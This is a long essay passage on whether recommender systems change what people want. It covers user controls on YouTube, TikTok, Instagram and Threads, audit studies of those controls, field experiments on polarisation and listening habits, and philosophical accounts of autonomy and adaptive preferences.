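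Designers with good intentions are still making decisions for other people. A paper on recommenders for social good points out that even designers who study their users carefully still decide what the system should do and whether it has succeeded. The paper calls for users and creators to be full co-designers. This would give more people a say, but a viewer who disagreed with her fellow co-designers would still get a feed that tried to change her in ways she hadn't chosen.

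### Letting users choose the direction

The best answer to these objections is to let each person decide how they want to change. Participants in the music trials did this by picking a genre. *What do you want to want?* (2022), a thesis from Radboud University in the Netherlands, calls the approach user-directed preference change and tests it on simulated users. These users could correct the recommender based on how they wanted their preferences to change, and the system combined their feedback with its own predictions.

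Suppose the system estimates the viewer's interest in documentaries at 0.2, and she says she would like it to be 0.6. If the system weights the two numbers equally, it will treat her interest as 0.4 and recommend documentaries more often than her behaviour justifies. If she develops the taste, that figure becomes accurate. Until then, her feed suits her less well than it could.

The thesis found that the method moved simulated users' preferences in the directions they wanted, with some loss of accuracy, but also made recommendations and preferences much more alike across users. This convergence may be a real danger if many people aspire to the same few things, though it may also result from how the simulation worked. It would be an odd result for a method meant to avoid imposing tastes on people. The thesis treats the method as only a partial solution because it considers each person's satisfaction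 but neglects effects on society.

Letting users choose doesn't remove the designer's influence either. Liang and Willemsen's participants chose their own genres, but the order of the list affected which ones they chose. The designer also has to decide which directions to offer and how quickly to move people along them. Still, a listener who picks jazz from a list knows she is making a choice and can reverse it, which she can't do with a change she hasn't noticed. A video service could do the same by offering viewers a month of gradually longer documentaries, then restoring their old feed unless they asked to continue.

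## Keep users able to change, and let them steer

A listener who picks jazz from a list is still choosing among options set by a designer. Under the last of the five positions, which is more general, designers should give users room to change at any time, in directions nobody planned, and the means to make the system follow. This position doesn't favour documentaries over gossip, or new tastes over old ones. If a viewer loses interest in gossip, her feed should let her move on, and return to it a year later if she wants.

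### How a record can confirm itself

Rakova and Chowdhury argue that recommenders can end up treating people's preferences and identities as immutable, a programming term for objects whose values can't be changed after they are created. They call this "algorithmic determinism". Although the system works only with probabilities, the feedback loop can fix its classification of a person.

Suppose a viewer's record puts her interests at 80% gossip and 20% documentaries, and the system fills a ten-item feed in those proportions. She now likes both equally and opens half of the items she sees of each kind, which is four gossip clips and one documentary. Gossip still gets 80% of her clicks, so a system that only counts clicks will leave the record unchanged month after month. A system that divides clicks by items shown would get 50% for both kinds and would soon rate the two interests equally.

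Ranking models that predict her response to each item avoid this mistake, but they can't help if candidate generation has already dropped most documentaries. Whether a classification becomes fixed depends on details like these, so designers have reason to check their systems, but the argument doesn't prove that feeds in general have the problem. Rakova and Chowdhury propose checking with barrier-to-exit, a measure of how much effort a user must make before the system registers a changed preference.

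### Identity transitions and intentional forgetting

An outdated record causes the most trouble when much of a person's life changes at once, as in a gender transition, a divorce or a change of career. Rakova and Chowdhury's main evidence is the survey of 283 transgender Facebook users that Haimson, Brubaker and colleagues describe in *Digital Footprints and Changing Networks During Online Identity Transitions* (2016). The survey ran for six weeks in 2014 and asked what had been difficult about transitioning on Facebook and what would have helped. The answers describe the difficulties in detail but can't show how common they were.

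Participants could remove their names from old photos only one photo at a time, and they couldn't delete photos that other people had posted. One woman reported that Facebook's automatic tagging suggested her birth name for pictures of her. About 8% of participants described moving to a new account instead of changing the old one. One man who did this gave up memories going back to seventh grade and his links to old friends. Another participant wanted "a sort of 'rebirth' of the account", which would wipe the profile clean but keep the friends.

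Haimson and colleagues recommend designing for forgetting as well as remembering. They ask what would happen if a site required people to do something to keep old posts, instead of keeping everything by default. Rakova and Chowdhury apply this idea, which they call "intentional forgetting", to recommenders, because nobody can unclick a link or unwatch a film.

It matters that forgetting is intentional, because not everyone wants to forget. In the survey, 124 people showed a wish to leave the past behind or manage its traces, 72 did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. One man kept his old photos because he wasn't trying to erase his past. A recommender that gradually discounts old behaviour forgets everything at the same rate, whereas intentional forgetting would let viewers choose what to drop, such as a year of gossip but not ten years of jazz.

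Much of the harm in the survey came from relatives, colleagues and old acquaintances seeing the wrong thing on someone's Facebook profile. A recommender's record of clicks is mostly hidden from other people, so an outdated feed will usually do less damage than an outdated profile. Still, *Social Media’s Role During Identity Changes Related to Major Life Events* (Corvite, Zhang and Haimson, 2022) found that being able to edit one's traces and control who sees what can ease identity changes other than gender transition.

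### Who supervises whom

Rakova and Chowdhury draw the feedback loop in two ways, one with the user as supervisor and one with the model as supervisor. Both drawings come from research on how people oversee aircraft, power plants and robots. The engineer Thomas Sheridan described five jobs of a human supervisor: planning the task, teaching the plan to the computer, monitoring what it does, intervening when necessary and learning from experience.

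Those five jobs help show which drawing a product resembles. On an ordinary feed, the software has a numerical target, compares each response with it and adjusts what it shows. The viewer can intervene by skipping a clip, but she has nowhere to set out a plan and can hardly tell whether skipping worked. *PILOT* (2025), a paper on tools for designing one's own feed, points out that the effect of viewing and liking on later recommendations is often hard to see. Some people don't know that an algorithm selects their feed, while others develop theories about it and change their behaviour to influence it.

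An ordinary feed is therefore closer to the drawing that shows the model as supervisor. But the company chose the model's target, so the company is the actual supervisor. To put the viewer in charge, the company would have to let her state a goal, see and correct what the system has inferred about her, and find out what difference her corrections made.

### What users can do in 2026

Most existing tools only let users intervene. According to *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), they mainly remove content that the platform would normally show. Meta's *User Control* list, updated in March 2026, includes a "not interested" button, a filter for unwanted words, a 30-day pause on suggested posts and a switch for political content.

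Newer tools let people tell recommender systems what they want. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced a tool called Your Algorithm for short videos in the United States, and by June 2026 the company had extended it to the whole app, worldwide in English. The tool shows users an AI-generated summary of the topics behind their recommendations and lets them type in topics they want to see more or less of. Posts recommended because of these topics carry a label such as "From Running", so users can monitor the system a little as well as steer it. TikTok's Manage Topics tool is cruder, with general categories such as travel, according to Search Engine Land.

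Other tools accept a written request but apply it only temporarily. On Threads, users can publish a post that begins "Dear Algo" and describes what they want. The request changes their feed for three days, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). YouTube has introduced a separate custom feed that follows a typed prompt until the prompt expires. One of the company's sample prompts, quoted in heise online's *YouTube: New homepage can be personalized via prompt*, is a request for something different from what the user normally sees.

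YouTube tells users that videos they watch in the custom feed are added to their ordinary watch history and may influence their main recommendations. Someone who spends an evening on a passing curiosity could then see more videos about it in their usual feed. Another tool lets people ask for videos in their own words, but it works only if they let YouTube keep a history of what they watch.

The nearest equivalent to intentional forgetting is a reset. Meta's *Reshape Your Instagram With a Recommendations Reset* (2024) announced a test of one. MacRumors' *Instagram Tests Recommendations Reset for Fresh Start* (2024) reports that it removes the data behind existing recommendations and prompts users to review the accounts they follow, after which the system starts learning again. The viewer would lose her jazz recommendations along with the gossip, and the gossip would come back if she still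 opened those clips out of habit.

People can also choose a feed that someone else designed. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* reports that there are tens of thousands of public custom feeds, some with tens of thousands of users. Threads users can adopt another person's "Dear Algo" request by reposting it.

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes some transparency and choice compulsory. Article 27 requires all but small online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language in their terms and conditions. The explanation must cover the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance and any options for changing them. If a platform offers several options, users must be able to switch between them at any time from the part of the site where the ranking appears. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in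 the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to assess things like a person's interests. A chronological feed of followed accounts is one way to do this.

These rules only partly help a viewer whose record is outdated. She could learn from the terms and conditions that viewing time matters, but not that her own clicks from March are keeping gossip in her feed. The version without profiling doesn't use those clicks, but it doesn't let her correct them either, so they may still count when she goes back to the personalised feed. Neither article requires a platform to follow written instructions.

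### Whether the buttons work

*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) is a Mozilla study of YouTube's user controls. The researchers recruited 22,722 volunteers to use a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Pressing the button activated one of YouTube's own controls, assigned at random. The researchers then checked how often YouTube still recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

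Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used automated accounts. In August 2022, each account watched 40 videos on a topic such as antitheism or right-wing politics, then repeated a single way of rejecting the topic 40 times. The two studies reached very different results:

| Control | Similar videos prevented (Mozilla) | Average fall in the topic's share of the home page (Liu and colleagues) |
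|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike a recommended video | 12% | 30% |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

The gap comes partly from what the researchers counted and probably also from how the users behaved. The automated accounts in the "not interested" group did nothing but reject the topic. Mozilla's volunteers kept using YouTube and, as Liu and colleagues point out, may have watched videos like the ones they had rejected.

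The channel button left almost nothing from the rejected channels on the automated accounts' home pages, but similar videos from other channels still appeared. In TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want it to do*, a YouTube spokesperson objects to Mozilla's study on related grounds, arguing that the controls apply to a particular video or channel, not a whole topic. Yet in Liu and colleagues' test, repeated use of "not interested" did remove most videos on a topic.

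No control significantly changed the suggestions beside a playing video. This result is hard to interpret because each account always opened the same video on the rejected topic for the check, so the suggestions may have matched that video. The home page figures are also rough, since each figure for a single topic and control is based on about 50 recommendations.

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test on TikTok. It used a new way to copy one account's viewing history to others, so that accounts with the same past could then behave differently. Among accounts with a history of watching cooking videos, those that kept watching them got a feed with 30.5% cooking videos. Skipping the videos reduced this to 16%, and pressing "Not Interested" reduced it to 4.75%, about the same as for an account with no such history. The accounts that pressed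 the button had watched each video first, so TikTok's system seems to have given the button more weight than the viewing.

The researchers ran the full experiment 15 times, with cooking, fitness and sports betting as topics. Pressing "Not Interested" worked better than skipping in 10 runs and about equally well in the other 5. Some accounts then started watching the topic again. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" if such an account received significantly more of the topic than one that went on rejecting it. This happened in 11 of the 15 runs after skipping, but in only 5 after pressing "Not Interested".

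If a recommender starts showing betting videos again after a user watches one, that is bad for someone who is trying to give up gambling and watched in a weak moment, but for someone who has changed her mind, it is the responsiveness that Rakova and Chowdhury want. The system can't tell these cases apart without asking. It could, for example, check with a user before bringing back a topic that she had rejected dozens of times.

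Real people are less persistent than automated accounts and have more than one interest. Kaplan and colleagues stress that a control can have a statistically clear effect and still disappoint its users. These three audits also tested buttons, not written requests. Meta's announcements of its newer tools don't include figures for how much a request changes a feed.

### Unused controls and extra work

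A common objection is that few people will use the controls. In Liu and colleagues' survey of American adults, 44% didn't know that YouTube's "Not interested" button existed, and 65% didn't know about "Don't recommend channel". But among people who knew about a button and had seen unwanted recommendations, over 80% had used it. Much of the low use therefore comes from lack of awareness, which companies could reduce by making the controls easier to find. On TikTok, for instance, users have to open the share menu or hold a finger on the video to find "Not Interested".

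Knowing about tools that ask people to set a direction may not be enough to get people to use them. In the interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), 21 participants described marking posts as "Not interested", while only three had chosen topics that interested them. People may find it easier to reject a post they see than to describe what is missing from their feed.

A control can be valuable even if most people never use it. Someone might reset her feed only once in ten years, after a divorce, and be very glad of the option. But users who don't steer get the default, and the duty to leave room for change doesn't settle whether that default should follow clicks, survey answers or an editor's judgement. Choosing a default requires an argument from one of the other positions.

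The controls also give users work that the company could have done. One of Mozilla's participants complained of having to "routinely" prune recommendations to stop them from coming back. Haimson and colleagues describe a heavier burden for people in transition, who had to go through their old photos and posts one by one, which made them revisit the past they wanted to leave. A "Dear Algo" request is public and lasts only three days, so a person who wanted fewer posts about alcohol would have to tell other users this and keep repeating it.

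Better tools would reduce the work. Participants in the Facebook survey asked for a way to untag photos in bulk. A single lasting instruction could also replace hundreds of button presses. Adopting someone else's feed takes even less effort, but the viewer then depends on a stranger's judgement of what she should see.

Companies may offer controls mainly to make people feel in charge. *PILOT* cites research in which control supported users' satisfaction and their perceived agency. But perceived agency can rise without any change in the feed, so a company that measures only how users feel could keep a button that does very little. It could also blame users who complain for not pressing the button.

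### Steering by acquired tastes

Suppose a year of recommendations has given the viewer a strong taste for gossip, and she uses the controls to ask for more of it. She is steering the feed, but according to a taste the feed gave her. Instagram's tool may encourage this because the list of topics users can edit is based on their recent activity, which earlier recommendations helped to shape.

Haimson and colleagues draw on the philosopher Judith Butler to discuss a similar problem. If systems of power help to construct people's identities, it is unclear how people can have a say in those identities. Butler's answer is that agency is possible within the constraints of such a system, but only as an active process that people keep repeating. Applied to a feed, this means that a viewer can have agency even though her tastes, like everyone's, are influenced, as long as she can keep revising them.

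That answer works for a viewer who feels some dissatisfaction. She can ask for something different from her usual feed and, if she dislikes the result, try again. It offers little to someone who has become so content with gossip that she never thinks of asking. If a recommender has weakened her wish to change, she won't use the controls. Protecting her would require limiting the system's influence or designing it to show her alternatives she hasn't asked for.

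A platform could at least make the change easier to notice. Instagram's summary shows a user which topics currently shape her recommendations. If it also showed last year's topics, she could see how much they had changed and decide whether she minded.

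## Do recommenders change what people want?

A list of last year's topics could show the viewer that her feed has changed, but not whether the recommender changed what she wants. She may have tired of documentaries on her own, or the system may have stopped offering them. All five positions depend to some extent on how much recommenders affect what people want. If the effect is very small, designers can follow behaviour with little risk, and limits on a system's influence protect people from very little. If it is large, a system that follows people's present tastes is partly following its own past recommendations.

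### Four outcomes

Studies of how recommenders affect people often merge four outcomes that need different kinds of evidence.

| Outcome | In the viewer's case | A design that could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| What people are shown | Her feed contains more gossip | Compare her feed with the one another method would have given her |
| What people do | She watches more gossip | Randomly assign people to different recommenders and compare their activity |
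| What people believe | She thinks better of a politician she keeps seeing | Random assignment, with surveys before and after |
| What people want once the recommender is gone | She looks for gossip where nothing recommends it | Random assignment, then the same unpersonalised choice for everyone |

A change in one of these doesn't imply a change in the next. Suppose the viewer opens half of the clips she sees, whatever their subject. If gossip goes from 50% to 80% of her feed, it will also go from 50% to 80% of her viewing, even though her taste hasn't changed.

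A recommender's effect on what people see is easier to establish than its effect on what they want. Twitter kept a randomly chosen group, including nearly two million daily active accounts, on a chronological feed without personalisation. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used this group for comparison and found that in six of seven countries the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. This is strong evidence about what the feed showed people, but it doesn't show whether anyone's politics changed.

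### Ratings and prices

Some of the earliest experiments tested whether a recommender's prediction could change people's own ratings. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), by Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues, reports three of them. In one, 206 people watched an episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5. The researchers told some of them that a recommender expected them to give it 4.5 stars, and others that it expected 1.5. Both numbers were made up. People who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22 on average, and the others gave it the following ratings:

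| When and how people saw the prediction | Prediction of 4.5 | Prediction of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 3.48 | 2.78 |
| After the episode | 3.43 | 2.88 |
| Before the episode, from a system described as still in testing | 3.08 | 2.83 |

In another experiment, researchers secretly raised or lowered some of a working recommender's predictions by 1.5 stars. Relative to the system's original predictions, the 51 people with raised predictions gave ratings about half a star higher than the 47 with lowered ones. In the last experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and each star added to or subtracted from a prediction moved the rating by about 0.35 stars.

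In the sitcom experiment, a predicted rating shown after the episode shifted people's ratings about as much as one shown beforehand, even though it couldn't have affected how much they enjoyed watching. The predictions therefore probably changed what people reported more than what they liked. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* treats such ratings as a distorted view of people's preferences that contaminates the data the system learns from.

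The Carlson School's *Shawn Curley* page describes a related study in which each extra star in a song's recommendation raised the price people were willing to pay for it by 10–15%. An effect on what people would pay is harder to dismiss as careless form-filling. But the study still measured people under the influence of a recommendation. To find out whether their taste had changed, researchers would have to see what they played a month later, with no stars shown.

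### Listening habits

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a far larger Spotify experiment on how recommendations affect behaviour. It covers two weeks of data from 2019 on 852,937 paying users in 17 countries, none of whom had played or followed a podcast on Spotify before. Everyone got a shelf of ten podcasts to try. For one group, a model chose the podcasts based mainly on each person's music listening. The other group got the podcasts most popular among people of the same age group, gender and country.

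The personalised shelf raised podcast streams per user by 28.9%. The increase came from people who would otherwise have played no podcasts. People who would have played some anyway streamed slightly fewer.

Holtz and colleagues also measured how varied each person's listening was, using a formula called Shannon entropy:

diversity = −Σ s ln s

Here, s is the share of a person's streams in one podcast category, such as comedy or true crime, and the sum covers all categories. Someone who listens to a single category scores 0. An even split between two categories scores 0.69, and an 80–20 split scores 0.50.

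Among people who played at least one podcast, average individual diversity was 11.5% lower in the personalised group. Holtz and colleagues caution that this isn't a causal estimate, because personalisation drew in extra listeners who might have kept to one category under any system. Diversity across the whole group rose by 6%, so individuals listened more narrowly but differed more from one another.

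This experiment comes closer to measuring what people want without a recommender because the shelf disappeared as soon as someone played or followed a podcast, and there were signs that it had affected listening in other parts of the app, which the experiment hadn't changed. But a listener who finds a true-crime podcast on the shelf and goes back to it the next day may always have liked such stories. In that case, the recommender helped her discover the podcast but didn't change her taste.

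Other field experiments have produced conflicting results. Holtz and colleagues cite one in which personalisation narrowed the range of what individuals consumed, even in the parts of a website that weren't personalised. In another, a recommender left the diversity of each person's choices unchanged or slightly higher but made different people's choices more alike. These studies used different algorithms and measures, so there may be no general answer about how recommenders affect diversity. The six-week music-genre trial came closer to measuring taste, but it had no comparison group.

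### Simulated years

Field experiments are usually short, so researchers use simulations to study longer periods. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated 24 months of shopping and music listening under eight recommenders, starting from real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening histories. Simulated users took an item from the recommender's list with a set probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose independently.

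At the end of the 24 months, users who had relied more on recommendations generally had more varied consumption, especially in music. But individual users' consumption became less varied over each simulation. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the gain in variety is illusory and that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume.

The simulation doesn't establish that recommendations cause the narrowing, because variety fell at every adoption rate, including zero, where users never take a recommendation. A likely cause is the rule for independent choices, which drew 40% of the options from items the user had already consumed most, 40% from items popular with everyone and only 20% from unfamiliar ones. Simulated users who choose this way may well narrow their consumption even without recommendations.

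The evidence that recommenders concentrate demand is better, because here the adoption rate made a clear difference. Barlacchi and colleagues measured inequality between items with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all items sell equally and close to 1 if a few items account for nearly all sales. With one recommender, the coefficient for Amazon rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did. But this result is about purchases, and like the results from Carroll and colleagues' simulated users, it depends on the rules researchers wrote for how people choose.

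### Switching the algorithm off

Most experiments on how recommenders affect beliefs concern politics. In a study published in 2023, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones during the 2020 US election. Between two weeks and three months after the change, they measured affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other. Milli and colleagues report that the researchers found no significant effect.

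*Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, describes two further experiments from the same election. In one, Facebook users saw less from sources that shared their politics, and in the other, they saw fewer reshared posts. Neither change reduced polarised opinions.

These results are informative because real people used their own accounts for weeks or months. They count against the idea that a ranked feed keeps people polarised from day to day and that turning it off would make them less so. But the participants had used ranked feeds before the experiment began. If those feeds had already changed them and the change had lasted, turning the ranking off would have no effect, even though the ranking had once had a large one.

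### Slanting the suggestions

Researchers can also test a recommender's effect by making it more biased instead of removing it. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this on a replica of YouTube, in four experiments that recruited 8,883 people in the United States.

In three of these, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more, each time from four suggestions. A balanced system offered two videos from each side. A slanted one offered three from the same side as the video just watched and one from the other. Viewing sessions averaged 23 minutes.

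The slanted system raised the share of like-minded videos people watched by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. Opinions barely moved on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The system's only clear effects on opinion were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among some moderates, both in the same experiment. The experiments were large enough to detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04 reliably. Moderates' opinions also differed depending on which side the opening video came from, so the survey questions could register a change of opinion.

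However, the difference in viewing was small. Over four choices, 6 to 12 percentage points means that each person watched, on average, about a quarter to a half of one extra like-minded video, which is unlikely to have changed many minds.

The remaining experiment used a stronger treatment. About 1,000 people watched a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage, and for some the videos became steadily more extreme. This made no detectable difference to their opinions. Liu and colleagues say their results don't rule out effects from months or years of exposure, or on a small group of susceptible people.

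Longer studies have found a similar gap between behaviour and attitudes. Liu and colleagues cite one with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news without detectably changing their attitudes. In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave Twitter users a week of the ranked feed and a week of the chronological one. They concluded that attitudes were more resistant to change than behaviour.

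Feelings about the other political side can still change within days if a ranking targets the right posts. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues re-ranked the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days. They showed some people more posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to political opponents, and others fewer. This changed how people felt about the other side, and seeing more of these posts immediately made people sadder and angrier. The researchers designed the ranking themselves, so the experiment shows what a feed can do, which may differ from what X's own ranking was doing.

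### Switching the algorithm on

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's ranking as it ran in the summer of 2023. X let people choose between a ranked feed, which was the default, and a chronological one. Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished.

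The experiment therefore measured the effect of switching the algorithm on for people who started on the chronological feed, and of switching it off for people who started on the ranked feed. The table gives both effects in standard deviations. For opinions, positive numbers mean a more conservative or pro-Kremlin answer.

| Outcome | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
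| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All policy and news questions combined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Engagement | 0.14 | −0.06 |

Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome in the table except partisanship and polarisation, while switching it off had no significant effect on any outcome. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. For example, 25.2% of those switched to the ranked feed considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

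Switching on and switching off had unequal effects. A significant result in one group and an insignificant result in another don't prove this alone, since the smaller effect might just be harder to detect. But the comparison for switching off included more people, 3,759 against 1,206 for switching on. If switching off had undone the effect of switching on, the combined opinion score would have been about −0.12. The published estimate and its p-value imply a 95% range of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes that value.

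Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. X's ranking showed people more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations than the chronological feed did. Among people switched to the ranked feed, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who weren't switched. As a result, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts. People who left the ranked feed kept following mostly the same accounts.

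If this is right, it also helps explain Meta's results, because turning off a ranking doesn't remove the accounts people found through it. People who leave the platform stop seeing those accounts, and Gauthier and colleagues point to a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised.

People had chosen their own starting feeds, which weakens this explanation. The researchers reweighted the two groups to match on characteristics such as age and education, and the difference remained. But people who choose a chronological feed may also want more control or react differently to what they see, and reweighting can't correct for that. The experiment also didn't switch the algorithm on and then off again for the same people. The evidence that its effects last comes from a different group, who were already using the ranked feed before the study began.

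The results also come from one platform at one time. X's ranking promoted conservative content in 2023, and opinions seem to have changed mainly among Republicans and independents. The company has since rebuilt the system.

Even so, this is the best evidence so far that a recommender in ordinary use can change people's preferences. Participants ranked policy areas by importance, which counts as a preference in the sense used here, and the ranked feed changed their answers. The study can't determine whether the change in people's minds would last by itself or only because the accounts they follow keep showing them the same arguments. If it depends on those accounts, someone who started over with a new account might soon return to their earlier priorities.

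### From weeks to years

The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests in its summary of the X study that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions about current issues. Tastes in entertainment could shift as slowly as identities or as quickly as opinions. Short experiments can't settle this, because they can't show whether small effects accumulate over time.

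Suppose a feed pushes someone's opinion by an amount d each week, and a fraction r of the accumulated effect survives from one week to the next. If r is below 1, the total after n weeks is

d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

A weekly push of 0.005 standard deviations adds up to 0.026 after seven weeks if r = 0.9, and to 0.035 if nothing fades. Even the X experiment was too small to detect either effect reliably, let alone tell them apart. After three years, the total is still only 0.05 if r = 0.9, but it reaches 0.78, a very large change, if nothing fades.

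A null result over seven weeks is therefore compatible with either almost no long-term effect or a very large one. A large effect may still be unlikely, since people also hear from friends, get bored and grow older, all of which can weaken a feed's influence. But the short experiments don't prove that years of use are harmless or that a small effect will keep growing.

Lasting changes in behaviour are ambiguous too. The field experiment with celebrity content showed that they can come from data the recommender has stored rather than from a change in people's tastes.

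Recommenders clearly affect what people see and do, and sometimes what they say and believe. There is much less evidence about what people want after the recommender is gone. The studies above either left a recommender or its traces in place or ended too soon for a taste to form. For now, the reason to limit a system's influence is therefore more a plausible risk than a measured harm. The argument for simply following behaviour assumes that people would have behaved much the same without the system, which is equally untested.

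### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would have to last long enough for tastes to form, and then take the recommender away. It could work like this:

1. Recruit people who are new to a service, and record what they choose from a catalogue that isn't personalised.
2. Randomly assign them to the normal recommender or to a much less personalised one for at least a year. Switch some of them from one to the other halfway through, in both directions.
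3. Then give everyone a blank account, with no history and no followed accounts, and the same catalogue in random order. Let them spend real time or money on what they choose.
4. Repeat this test a month later and again after six months.

If people who had used the normal recommender still chose more gossip than the others, the system would have changed something about them as well as its own records. They might simply know more gossip programmes, so the catalogue should contain only titles that are new to everybody, each with a short description. Any remaining difference would be hard to explain except as a change of taste. If the two groups chose alike, the recommender had probably affected their behaviour only through what it showed them. The choices of people who switched halfway would show whether such changes reverse.

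To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, the experiment would need about 6,300 people still in each group at the end. Detecting a difference of 0.02 would require about 39,000. Twitter's control group was many times larger than that, and a company with such a group could add surveys and a final test at modest cost.

Keeping people in the study would be harder. Those with a duller feed would probably use the service less or quit, as lower engagement with chronological feeds suggests, and those who stayed would be unusually patient or keen. The researchers would therefore also have to test the people who left.

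Randomly assigning individuals would also miss any effect on what creators produce, a point Milli and colleagues raise about the Meta experiment. If a ranking promotes gossip, creators will make more of it, and users in both groups will see the result. To capture this, a company would have to change the recommender for whole countries or language communities, so that creators there had a reason to make something else. It would then be comparing a few dozen communities instead of thousands of individuals, so it could detect only a fairly large effect.

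## Which changes of preference are acceptable, and who may judge?

An experiment could show that a recommender had changed people's tastes without showing whether the change was acceptable. That depends partly on how the change came about and whether the new preference is still the person's own. It also depends on whether the person judges the change before or after it happens, because she may approve of a result she would once have hated.

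### When a changed preference is still one's own

Suppose a viewer used to prefer documentaries and wished she watched more of them. After a year on a feed ranked by engagement, she prefers gossip. She also no longer wishes she watched more documentaries, because the feed kept showing her clips in which likeable people mocked anyone who watches television to improve themselves. She now regards her old wish as snobbery, and she is content.

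On a structural account of autonomy, a preference is a person's own if it fits with the rest of her present attitudes. Frankfurt's theory is structural because its only test is whether she endorses her desire. Bonicalzi and colleagues list other structural theories, based on her judgement of what is worthwhile or on her long-term plans. The viewer could pass any of these tests, because the feed changed her attitudes as well as her taste.

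Supporters of structural accounts usually accept this result even for people who have been brainwashed. In an example by the philosopher Alfred Mele, Ann is a hard-working academic by her own choice. Her colleague Beth has other priorities until brainwashers secretly give her values like Ann's. If only present attitudes matter, Beth is now as autonomous as Ann.

On historical accounts, whether a preference is autonomous also depends on where it came from. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin holds that people are autonomous if, on reflection, they endorse both their ends and the way those ends were formed. One could test this by telling the viewer what the feed did and asking whether she minds. If she feels tricked, her taste for gossip isn't autonomous. But she may not mind, because she will be judging the feed by attitudes it gave her.

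Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes a government that nudges someone who prefers a child-free life into adopting a child. The new parent comes to love the child and, on reflection, endorses the change. Pettigrew concludes that by Dworkin's criterion the government has not violated the parent's autonomy, although the nudge still seems wrong.

In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman addresses this problem by asking whether the person resisted the desire while it was developing, or would have resisted if she had paid attention to the process. A lack of resistance doesn't count if something was impairing her ability to reflect, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. For the viewer, the test is whether she would have objected in March, when she still wanted documentaries, if someone had shown her which clips the system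 was choosing and how they were affecting her. If she would have, her present contentment doesn't make the taste her own.

Christman's account handles manufactured approval better than Dworkin's, but it also rules out some changes that seem fine, such as when a teenager who resists every poetry lesson grows into an adult who loves poetry and is grateful to the teacher. Everyone's tastes also come partly from family, friends and advertising, so a historical account has to separate the influences that undermine autonomy from the ordinary ones. Bonicalzi and colleagues note that this is hard to do without being arbitrary.

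Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, traces the difficulty to the question of when a person has to endorse a preference to count as autonomous. If endorsing it while she has it is enough, some addicts count as autonomous. If she has to endorse it before she acquires it, many people changed by parenthood do not.

Showing a viewer how her feed has changed is therefore most useful while her tastes are still changing. Her answer after three months would be better evidence than her answer after a year, because she would still have some of her old attitudes.

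### Tastes that adapt to what is on offer

A preference can have a suspect history even if nobody tried to change it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes, decides they are sour and stops wanting them. Elster calls this an adaptive preference. The fox's desires have shrunk to fit his options without his noticing, which differs from deliberately learning to be content with what one has.

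Something similar could happen on a feed. If candidate generation drops most documentaries, a viewer may gradually stop thinking of herself as someone who watches them. She would then accurately report in a satisfaction survey that her feed gives her what she wants. Elster argues that satisfied desires are weak evidence of good options if the options have shaped the desires.

He suggests checking whether the person was free to have the thing she doesn't want. A fox who turns down grapes within easy reach isn't rejecting them because he can't have them. A video service could test this by putting good documentaries back in the viewer's feed for a few weeks. If her interest returned, she had probably lost it because they had disappeared. If it didn't, she might have tired of documentaries, or her new habits might have become too strong to undo in a few weeks.

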